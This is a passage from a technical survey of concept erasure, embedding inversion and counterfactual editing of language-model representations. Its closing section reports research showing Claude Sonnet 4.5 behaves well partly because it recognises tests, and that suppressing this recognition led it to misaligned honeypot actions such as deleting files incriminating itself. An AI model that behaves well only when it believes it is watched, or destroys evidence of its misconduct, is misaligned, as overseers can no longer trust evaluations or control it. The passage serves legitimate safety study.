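MUtE, the method from Saillenfest, is designed to match the groups' whole distributions, and it derives the map from erasure. An ideal eraser gives every group the same distribution but lets anyone who knows the concept's value recover the original vector, so it must apply an invertible function $f_i$ to each group $i$.

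Running the function of another group backwards then gives the counterfactual:

$$x_{Z\leftarrow j}=f_j^{-1}(f_i(x)).$$

A text and its counterfactual thus share one erased vector. In the example with a single entry, the eraser could leave the women's values unchanged and send a man's value $x$ to $(x-4)/2$, so that both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The woman's biography at 1 then stays at 1 when erased. Inverting the men's function at 1 gives 6, the same answer as linear transport, so a woman's biography at 1 and a man's at 6 have the same erased value.

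Perfect erasure doesn't determine which texts form a pair. Mapping a man's value $x$ to $(4-x)/2$ would hide gender equally well, but it would pair the woman at 1 with a man at 2. Saillenfest narrows the choice of mapping by assuming that changing a concept roughly shifts the vector in a fixed direction, as many studies of language models have found.

In practice, MUtE builds the functions by repeating two steps:

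1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way, whatever their group.
2. Within each group, and for each entry separately, replace every value with the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution.

The second step corrects the distribution of each entry but not the relationships between entries. The next rotation mixes the entries, so the following round can correct some of those relationships. The first round also moves each group's median to the origin, so the counterfactuals differ from the originals mainly by a shift. Every step is reversible, and undoing the steps with the target group's functions produces a counterfactual.

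Since each group has its own function, MUtE needs to know the concept's value for every vector. Saillenfest assumes that a classifier can read this value from the vector without error. This is an idealisation, because the theory also assumes that vectors from each group can occur anywhere in the space, which makes some errors unavoidable. A classification error can move a vector far from where it should go. If a man's biography is at 1, a value more typical of women, its female counterpart should be at −1.5. But if the classifier labels the biography as a woman's, asking for the opposite gender moves it to 6. Saillenfest observed such movements in the wrong direction on artificial data.

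On BERT's vectors for the biographies, MUtE lowered the accuracy of nonlinear gender classifiers to 53.2%, about the same as guessing, while accuracy on professions stayed at 70.2%, well above the results for FaRM and KRaM. On the tweets, however, accuracy on sentiment was about two points lower with MUtE than with either of them.

Saillenfest also added counterfactual vectors to the training data of profession classifiers to teach them to ignore gender. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.171 to 0.136 with mean shifts, 0.099 with linear transport and 0.105 with MUtE using predicted genders. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.9%, 73.3% and 76.1%, respectively. For biographies, MUtE was therefore more accurate than linear transport but not fairer. For tweets, it left a smaller gap than linear transport, 0.109 compared with 0.144.

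### Turning a vector back into a sentence

None of these scores reveals what else a map changed. Embedding inversion offers a way to look, by reconstructing a text from its vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed their method, vec2text, to find out whether someone who obtained stored vectors could recover private documents. It works on encoders that compute one vector for a whole passage, such as GTR-base, a model for searching text:

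1. A language model trained on pairs of vectors and texts writes a first guess.
2. The encoder computes the vector of that guess.
3. A second language model reads the target vector, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a corrected text.
4. The last two steps repeat until the vectors are close enough or a limit is reached.

In one example, the text gives the date and place of birth of the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the wrong day, year and town. The second had the right year but still the wrong day and town, even though its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target, where 1 means the same direction. Two more corrections recovered the text exactly.

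A decoded text can differ from the original even if nobody has edited the vector. Vec2text recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly when it compared several candidate corrections in each round, and 41% when it followed only one. For passages of about 81 tokens, with a different encoder, the best result was 8%. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) followed one candidate per round for up to five rounds and exactly recovered 11.1% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters from GTR-base and 24.5% from a newer OpenAI encoder.

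### Which words an edit changes

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, applied vec2text to edited vectors. They trained it on passages of 64 tokens and then on the biographies, using GTR-base as the encoder. To allow for the decoder's errors, they decoded each biography's vector both before and after the edit. They then ranked words by

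$$\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{edited})}{p(w\mid\text{unedited})},$$

where $p$ is the word's share of all the words in the decoded texts.

Avitan and colleagues decoded 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women. When linear transport moved men's vectors towards women's, "Ms", "Marie" and "maternal" became more frequent, and "himself", "enterprise" and "hardware" less frequent. Doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". In the other direction, "Mr", "developer" and "managers" became more frequent, and "classrooms" and "caring" less frequent. The titles, pronouns and first names form a consistent pattern, but many of the other words are weak evidence. Ranking by ratio favours rare words, and they excluded only words that occurred fewer than five times. Their lists also include meaningless strings such as "1215242727".

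Human readers confirmed that the edits usually changed the subject's apparent gender. After linear transport, they judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%, and 86% of the men's to be about women, up from 10%. LEACE should leave the gender unclear, but readers marked only 8% of the women's biographies and 4% of the men's as unclear, and judged 66% of the women's to be about men. English biographies nearly always use "he" or "she", so the decoder probably produces one of them even when the vector doesn't indicate a gender. Decoded text is therefore more useful for checking that a concept was changed than for checking that it was removed.

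Some edits also changed the profession. Linear transport turned a nurse's master's degree in nursing into one in cardiology. A stronger version, which pushes vectors further along the difference between the means, turned a male doctor with the credential MD into a woman with the credential RN (registered nurse).

Avitan and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence that language models encode subtle cues correlated with gender. But the maps would produce these changes even if the encoder kept gender and profession entirely separate, because they map one whole group onto the other, including its mix of professions. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, a map from women to men that matches the distributions exactly must change at least 60 of every 100 women from nurses to another profession. The changed words therefore reflect how the two collections of biographies differ,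 and only some of those differences are effects of gender.

### The test on 628 biographies

Saillenfest compared the three maps by decoding the edited GTR vectors of 628 biographies with fewer than 32 tokens. MUtE ran for four rounds. It used the true gender labels, so this test doesn't show what happens when a classifier predicts the wrong gender. The reference for each biography was the same text with its gendered words swapped by rule.

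The table gives the share of gendered words, such as "she" or "Mr", that matched the target gender. BLEU measures how much the decoded text overlaps with the reference in words and short phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words using another language model's representations. The first row shows the decoder's results on the vectors of the reference texts themselves.

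| Decoded vector | Matching gender words | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 98% | 78.7 | 0.98 |
| Mean shift | 46% | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Linear transport | 65% | 60.5 | 0.97 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 | 0.93 |
| Linear imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 | 0.93 |

Saillenfest argues that the mean shift and linear transport score well on BLEU because they change too little. This is partly right, because a short biography contains only a few gendered words, and leaving them unchanged reduces the overlap only slightly. In one published example, linear transport produced "He received her BA" and left the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

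This doesn't explain MUtE's low score, however. The reference already has the new gender, so a perfect edit would score about 78.7. MUtE loses 46 points, compared with 18 for the other two maps, and many of its changes are unrelated to gender. In the same example, the subject studied at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and earned a doctorate at the University of South Carolina. MUtE changed both pronouns correctly, but it also moved the college to South Carolina and placed the doctorate at a made-up university in Pennsylvania.

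Elaasar and Lopes warn that a high BERTScore doesn't show whether names and numbers survive decoding. They found scores above 0.87 for every kind of prose they tested, including sets in which the decoder recovered few texts exactly.

The last row of the table comes from a linear map that Saillenfest fitted to imitate MUtE's counterfactuals. It changed more of the gendered words than MUtE did and kept about as much of the wording, so MUtE's advantage over linear transport doesn't depend on a nonlinear map. That advantage may come partly from making larger changes. One could test this by lengthening the mean shift until it lost as much wording as MUtE, then comparing the shares of correct gender words.

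### Separating the edit from the decoder

When a fact changes in a decoded text, the cause may be the edit or the decoder. In the example of the doctor who became a nurse, the licence number also changed from 67 to 325 and the surname became a first name, and gender explains neither change. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder often alters numbers and places, and that they couldn't fully separate its errors from the effects of the edit.

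Decoding the unedited vector gives a baseline for the decoder's errors, which can also affect information about profession. When Avitan and colleagues trained a profession classifier on decoded but unedited biographies, its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 86.4% for the originals. This loss can't be detected from fluency, because the decoded biographies were more predictable to language models than the originals, with or without an edit. That suggests the decoder replaces unusual details with typical ones.

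The baseline can still underestimate the decoder's errors on edited vectors, because the decoder was trained only on vectors of real texts. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR vectors, the vectors remained almost as useful for search, but the decoded texts' BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. MUtE's low BLEU score could therefore come from damage to the vectors' content or from the decoder's errors on unfamiliar vectors.

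One can check the decoded text by encoding it again and comparing its vector with the edited one. If the two are far apart, the text doesn't faithfully reflect the edit. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for a decoder that writes clinical trial abstracts, including from vectors that don't come from any existing abstract. Moving the vectors along directions for the participants' age and sex changed the abstracts as expected.

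A close match still doesn't guarantee the right details, as the second guess about Nabo Gass shows. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which another decoder's texts had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 but shared almost no wording with the originals. Patterns across thousands of decoded texts are therefore better evidence about an edit than a changed name or date in a single text.

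Inversion also works best on vectors designed to summarise a passage, whereas many edits target the internal vectors of a language model. *Rep2Text* (2025) adapted vec2text to the vector of a passage's last token in such a model and found that the adapted method sometimes produced unrelated or repetitive text. A decoder built for these vectors did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, though not on every example.

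## When the edit hits the wrong information

The maps between men's and women's biographies changed some professions along with the genders, because the two groups differ in profession as well as gender. Similarly, erasure meant to remove gender can remove profession instead, or leave behind gender information that doesn't show up in the group averages.

### Probes that use correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a feature correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

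Their proof assumes favourable conditions for the probe. The concept and the task have separate entries in the representation, so an ideal edit would delete the concept entries and keep the task entries. The probe is a support vector machine, as in INLP, so only the points nearest the boundary determine the gap between the classes. If a task feature also separates those points correctly, giving it some weight widens the gap, so the best probe uses it.

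Suppose the first entry of a vector indicates gender (positive for men) and the second indicates profession (positive for surgeons). Male surgeons are at (1, 1), female nurses at (−1, −1), male nurses at (3, −1) and female surgeons at (−3, 1). The first entry alone predicts gender perfectly, but the nearest groups, male surgeons and female nurses, are only 1 from the boundary. The profession entry also separates these two groups. A probe with weights (1, 1) uses both entries and puts all four groups 1.41 from the boundary, so training selects it.

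INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). Male surgeons and female nurses both move to (0, 0), male nurses to (2, −2) and female surgeons to (−2, 2). Before the edit, a head that uses only the profession entry ignores gender and is always right. After the edit, the same head gives male surgeons and female nurses the same score, and its score depends on gender as much as on profession. A second round of INLP would erase both entries.

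Someone who saw the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the head uses gender. The controls in amnesic probing might not reveal the error. Removing one random direction from a large vector would again do little harm. Restoring the gender label after the first round would let a new head recover every profession, because a score of 0 now means "surgeon" for a man and "nurse" for a woman.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, INLP's first round either mixes concept features with task features or damages the task features while leaving the concept intact. Later rounds can't repair this damage, and enough of them can reduce the whole representation to zero.

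Real representations don't have such tidy entries, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They tried to remove the presence of negation words when the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the author's gender when it was to decide whether a tweet mentions another user, and the author's race when it was to decide whether a tweet is positive. They trained each classifier on texts with a single value of the concept, so that it couldn't learn to use the association between concept and task, and then froze it. Removing the concept should have made no difference to this "clean" classifier.

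They then varied how often the concept and the task label agreed in the data used for INLP. Whenever the two were associated, the contradiction classifier fell to chance accuracy and the tweet classifiers fell below 60%. The contradiction classifier did not fall to chance when the two were unrelated, which suggests that the association caused the damage, not just the number of rounds. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers used concepts they had never learned to use.

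Stopping INLP early can leave a model's predictions more sensitive to the concept than they were at the start. In a test with artificial sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. When the two agreed in 80% of the sentences, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the stage where task accuracy began to fall. The shift was smaller before INLP began.

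Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues proved that an encoder can mix gender into its output, keep the adversary from predicting gender better than chance, and still separate the professions by a wider margin than an encoder that has removed gender. In their contradiction task, adversarial training made a classifier that had not relied on negation words start to rely on them.

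Canby and colleagues object that researchers had shown such failures only in models trained further after the edit, whereas an explanation concerns a model as it is. The objection doesn't apply to the INLP results above, because Kumar and colleagues kept the classifiers frozen.

Using mean projection or LEACE, which don't train a probe, partly fixes the problem. If the four groups in the example are equally common, the men's mean is (2, 0) and the women's is (−2, 0), so both methods leave the profession entry unchanged. INLP still removes (1, 1), because the width of the gap doesn't depend on how common each group is. But if 80% of the men are surgeons and 80% of the women are nurses, the means are (1.4, 0.6) and (−1.4, −0.6), and mean projection and LEACE alter the profession entry too. Fitting the eraser on data in which the concept and the task are unrelated therefore helps, and one way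 to get such data is to leave out some of the male surgeons and female nurses.

Kumar and colleagues recommend trying any removal method on a clean classifier first. They also propose a check that needs no edit, the spuriousness score. It compares a classifier's accuracy with that of a clean one on texts that break the association, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons. If the clean classifier labels 90% of these correctly and the other 60%, the score is $|1-0.6/0.9|=0.33$. Across classifiers of the artificial sentences, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing sentence length directly.

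However, training a classifier on only one value of a concept doesn't always stop it from using that concept's entry in the representation. In the four-group example, the gender entry is 3 for male nurses and 1 for male surgeons, so a classifier trained only on men would learn to use it to distinguish nurses from surgeons.

### Equal averages, unequal groups

When gender and profession are associated, the difference between the average man's and the average woman's vector is partly a difference between professions. He and colleagues separate the two parts:

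$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1}_{\text{within professions}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{through profession}}.$$

Here $Z$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $q$ is the share of surgeons. For nurses (0) and surgeons (1), $c$ is the covariance between the vector and gender, $\rho$ the share of men, and $\mu$ the mean vector. With the 80% shares, the formula gives

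$$(0.7,\,0.3)=(0.64,\,0)+(0.06,\,0.3).$$

LEACE has to cancel the whole sum, so it changes the profession entry. The task-conditional version cancels only $c_0$ and $c_1$, which here lie entirely along the gender entry. The table shows the score of the head that uses only the profession entry.

| Group | Share | Original | INLP, one round | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
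| Male surgeons | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Male nurses | 10% | −1 | −2 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Female nurses | 40% | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

As before, LEACE equalises the averages for men and women by creating a gap within each profession. It changes every score by 0.6, although the head does not use gender. The task-conditional version correctly shows no effect. It would still show an effect if the head used the gender entry, because it replaces that entry with a fifth of the profession entry.

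Opposite differences within groups can also cancel out and hide a concept that the head does use. Suppose an entry is 1 point higher for women than for men among nurses and 1 point lower among surgeons, and the four combinations of gender and profession are equally common. The averages for men and women are equal, so LEACE doesn't change the entry. A head that uses this entry treats men and women in the same profession differently, but the estimated effect of gender is zero. INLP's inventors allowed for such cases by training the gender classifier in each round on a single profession.

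A probe trained on the whole collection can miss this kind of leakage. He et al. distinguish it from what the task label reveals. In the example, profession alone gives a score of 0.8 for detecting gender, where 0.5 is guessing. In their chest X-rays, whether a lung had collapsed gives 0.886 for detecting a chest tube. After LEACE, the vectors still revealed chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, where a classifier given both the vectors and the diagnosis scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before LEACE. The best classifier that used only the vectors scored 0.804, lower than the diagnosis alone, which made the vectors seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

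Most of this remaining signal is nonlinear, and task-conditional LEACE also leaves it in, with a score of 0.767. Subtracting the average difference between patients with and without a tube, the same calculation as Oracle LEACE, increased the leakage. Across three image models, this subtraction raised neural networks' scores within the diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors.

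Erasing a concept within each task class helps most when the concept and the task are strongly associated. He and colleagues tested this task-conditional erasure on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. LEACE harmed a linear classifier by shifting the groups relative to each other, and for the most strongly associated third of the pairs, the task-conditional version avoided about two thirds of that harm. For the least associated third, it did slightly more harm than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

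The method also needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis. The X-ray collection had only about 100 images for fitting the method that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. On new images, a linear classifier detected tubes within the diagnosis groups slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606).

For explanations, erasing gender within professions is the right choice when the question is whether a head treats male and female nurses differently.

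### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can also fail by changing the concept too little or other properties too much. Canby and colleagues call the extent of the intended change completeness and the preservation of other properties selectivity. They measure both with validation probes, which are trained on different sentences than the probes that guide the edit. The concept and the other property are unrelated in the validation probes' training data, so neither helps a probe predict the other.

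In their experiments on verb agreement, the concept is the subject's number. The other property is the number of a different noun just before the missing verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys … the door". For a removal, completeness is

$$1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,d(\hat P,P^*),$$

where $k$ is the number of values the concept can have, $\hat P$ the validation probe's output after the edit, and $P^*$ the intended output, with equal probability for every value. The distance $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the edit changes the value instead, $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1, and the factor $k/(k-1)$ drops out.

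Suppose that after a removal the probe gives singular a probability of 0.8 and plural 0.2, and the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The probe's output is 0.3 away from equal probabilities, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is $1-0.3/0.5=0.4$. Selectivity is 1 minus the change for "keys" divided by the largest possible change, or $1-0.2/0.9=0.78$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here 0.53. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

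Canby and colleagues compared two methods that remove a concept, INLP and R-LACE, with four that change its value, AlterRep and three gradient methods. A gradient method trains a neural network to predict the concept, then shifts the vector's entries, within a fixed limit, so that the network predicts the new value. The table gives each method's highest reliability at the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They didn't test R-LACE on the two larger Pythia models.

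| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| R-LACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Best gradient method | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On BERT, AlterRep's advantage over INLP came entirely from completeness, since its selectivity was slightly lower (0.72, compared with 0.78). But INLP was more reliable on all three Pythia models, so changing a value isn't always more reliable than removing it. The gradient methods did best everywhere except in BERT's last three layers. The comparison includes no nonlinear removal method, so it can't show whether their advantage comes from using a nonlinear probe or from changing the value.

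The gradient methods were developed to fool image classifiers with small changes, and they might fool the validation probes in the same way. The edits also changed the models' choice of verbs, so they affected more than the probes. But a high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the edited vector resembles the vector of a sentence with the other grammatical number.

More complete edits generally had larger effects on the choice of verb. But the gradient methods had their largest effects at strengths above the most reliable one. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. Choosing the strength that changes behaviour most therefore risks damaging other properties. It is better to set the strength with validation probes before looking at the model's behaviour.

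Selectivity covers only labeled properties. Here there was one such property, and about 83% of the test sentences lacked the second noun needed to measure it. A high score therefore doesn't rule out other damage, so it still matters to start with an eraser that changes little. Many researchers haven't switched to one. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cited INLP without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

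### Removing the answer itself

Most studies can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows in advance which concepts the model uses. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where the features that matter are known from theory. A model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the second follows from the first. "She bought roses" implies "She bought flowers", but "She didn't buy roses" doesn't imply "She didn't buy flowers". The answer depends on which noun phrase, if either, is more general and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

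The experiment used INLP to remove each feature from the summary vector just before the classification head. The table shows results for a large RoBERTa model that had extra training on such inferences and answered 79.8% of the questions correctly before any edit.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 |
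| Direction of the context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
| Both features | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct answer | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

By amnesic probing's logic, the model uses neither feature and hardly uses the correct answer. That conclusion can't be right, because the head still answers 78% of the questions correctly from the edited vectors. Another RoBERTa model did lose 16.5 points when the correct answer was removed, but only 1.7 when both features were removed.

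Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removes too few directions from a large vector that may store the same information many times. This is only a partial explanation, because INLP continues until its linear probes fail, which should remove the linear copies. Nonlinear traces are probably the better explanation. Rozanova and colleagues dismiss them because they consider the head linear, but RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function, so it can use such traces.

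The random control didn't help here, because removing a few random directions didn't lower accuracy either. Rozanova and colleagues therefore propose the opposite edit, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP finds and removes all the others. They added these directions one step at a time. Accuracy rose much faster than with random directions when INLP had found the directions for the correct answer, for the relation between the phrases, or for both features together. It rose only slightly faster when INLP had found them for the direction of the context.

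Mnestic probing can thus find evidence that a model uses information even when removal does not. But it shows only that certain directions are enough for good predictions. The head may not need them, and they may include correlated features. The method also requires many comparisons with random directions, because in some trials as few as three of these restored the original accuracy.

### What null and positive results support

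If removing a concept changes nothing, the head doesn't depend on the directions that the edit removed. Concluding that it doesn't use the concept also requires evidence that the test could have detected such use. A good check is to remove something the head certainly needs, such as the correct answer. If that has no effect either, the first null result is uninformative. Newly trained nonlinear probes should also be unable to recover the concept from the edited vectors, both across the whole collection and within each task class.

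If removal changes the predictions, the head depends on something in the removed directions or behaves unreliably on vectors unlike those it was trained on. To separate these explanations, one can apply the same edit to a head known not to use gender. If that head's predictions change just as much, the original effect isn't evidence that the first head uses gender. Repeating the edit within each profession tests whether the effect came only from the correlation between gender and profession. An effect that remains after both checks is good evidence that the head uses gender, or something that varies with it among people in the same profession.

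## Interventions inside generative language models

A biography classifier makes one prediction per text, whereas a generative language model predicts one token at a time and adds each to the text before predicting the next. An edit to a generative model can therefore affect a series of predictions.

There are also many more places to make the edit. The model computes a vector for every token at every layer, which comes to 3,200 vectors for a text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers. Removing gender from one of them may have little effect, because attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, lets a later layer recover the gender from another token, such as "she". An edit can also change the text that the model goes on to read. If it makes the model write "he" instead of "she", all later predictions depend on "he", even if the edit is no longer applied.

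### Erasing a concept from every layer

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies the LEACE formula to every token's vector at the input of every layer. It fits the erasers in order:

1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of labelled text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and edit them.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors, then fit and edit again at the input of the next layer.

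Fitting the erasers in order matches each one to the vectors that the edited model actually produces. Fitting them all to the unedited model would be simpler, but it could miss some of the information. Suppose a layer normally marks verbs in the first entry of its output. If its input has lost every linear trace of verbs, the layer may rebuild the information from nonlinear traces or neighbouring words and store it in the second entry. An eraser fitted to the unedited model would clear only the first entry.

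INLP can't do this job, because the damage from editing several layers turns the model's output into gibberish.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing in the parts-of-speech test that compared LEACE with SAL on LLaMA 7B. They ran the test on three of Meta's LLaMA models and four Pythia models. For each family, they took two samples of about 4.2 million tokens from text like its training data, one to fit the erasers and one to measure the loss. A tagging program labeled the parts of speech. They compared LEACE with SAL and with removing the same number of random directions, chosen anew for each batch of text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

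| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

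LEACE raised the loss by at least 1.04 bits per byte in every model, while random removal raised it by at most 0.09. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech.

The size of the effect is less certain. Three of the Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a method that ignores context. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model do worse than that, so the edit probably also gave later layers vectors they couldn't process properly. The random control may not detect this damage because, although it removes as many directions as LEACE, random directions probably account for much less of the variation between vectors than the ones that encode parts of speech.

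A rise in loss also doesn't show how the model's writing changes. Belrose and colleagues wanted further tests with narrower concepts to check whether scrubbing changes behaviour as expected.

### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Comparing texts written with and without an edit is harder than comparing losses, because language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. Two continuations of the same prompt can differ even if nobody has edited the model. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by separating the model's scores from the randomness:

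$$w_t=\arg\max_w\,\big[\ell_t(w)+u_t(w)\big].$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the model's score for token $w$ at position $t$, and $u_t(w)$ is random noise. The model picks the token with the highest sum of the two. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the model picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. To find the counterfactual text, one replaces the scores with the edited model's and keeps the same noise.

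Suppose the scores for "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon" are 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.3, 0.9 and −0.5. The totals are 2.3, 1.9 and −0.5, so the model writes "Paris". An edit that raises the score for "Rome" by 0.5 brings its total to 2.4, and the model writes "Rome" instead. If the edit raises it by only 0.3, the model still writes "Paris". With fresh noise for each run, even two runs of the unedited model would give different answers 49% of the time.

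For a text that already exists, nobody has a record of the noise. The algorithm therefore draws noise that could have produced the text. At each position, it works in three steps:

1. Draw a total for the token that was actually written, from a Gumbel distribution centred near $\log\sum_w e^{\ell_t(w)}$.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, allowing only values below the first total.
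3. Subtract the scores from the totals to get the noise.

The same text can have several counterfactuals, because many values of the noise would have produced it.

The choice of mechanism is also an assumption. A program could instead divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draw a random number and pick the token whose stretch contains it. Both mechanisms produce each text with the same probability, but they can give different counterfactuals, as in De Lara's example of the drug trial. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their mechanism on the grounds that it is simple and that similar models have long been used in research on how people make choices.

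### Side effects in the text

They applied the method to five altered versions of GPT2-XL or a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Two of the alterations edited vectors while the model was running. One shifted them to encourage truthful answers, and the other used linear transport to move the vectors for men's biographies towards those for women's. Two used MEMIT, a technique that changes facts stored in the model's weights, to change the location of the Louvre to Rome and that of koalas to New Zealand. The last was instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions.

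For each alteration, the original model continued 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, for up to 25 tokens each. The researchers then generated the counterfactual continuations. Few of the sentences had anything to do with the alterations, so a precise edit should have left most continuations unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise, but even its continuations differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. Shifting the vectors changed the text more, even though it changes none of the model's weights.

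Some of these changes are intended, since many Wikipedia sentences are about people and an edit to gender should change some of them. Edit distance can also make a small effect look large, because one changed token alters the input for every token after it. The noise is tied to position in the text, so an extra token near the beginning also pairs every later token with noise drawn for a different position.

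The Louvre edit shows that side effects can be hard to identify. Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 texts in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. In one, a museum established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The new founder could be unintended damage, but a museum in Rome would plausibly have a different history. After writing "Rome", the model might have named a pope without any further editing. To check this, one could give the unedited model the sentence up to "Rome" and let it continue with the same noise.

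### Does a model behave well because it recognises a test?

Developers test language models in invented scenarios, and recent models often remark that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

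Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an attempt to measure the effect of this recognition by editing the model's vectors. At every token, the researchers subtracted a vector $v$ associated with being tested:

$$h'=h-\alpha v.$$

They tried fourteen such vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts. One of these was the model's vector for a statement that the assistant "is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", minus its vector for a statement that the assistant is having a conversation with a user. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few directions, called features, from the many it has learned. People had given these features labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

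This edit is a shift, like adding the difference between two group means, rather than an erasure. It moves every vector by the same amount, whether or not the vector contains any sign of a test. The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ by trial and error, looking for large effects that didn't garble the output, and excluded any responses that were still garbled.

The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table compares this test with two others.

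| Test | Responses that mention being tested, no edit | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions, most effective edit | Claude Sonnet 4, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All fourteen edits made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention less often that it was being tested in the honeypots, but some caused no misaligned actions. In one scenario, the unedited model didn't mention a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but the edited model deleted them. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the edits, some of which made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that training had also improved it in other ways.

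### Controls and rival explanations

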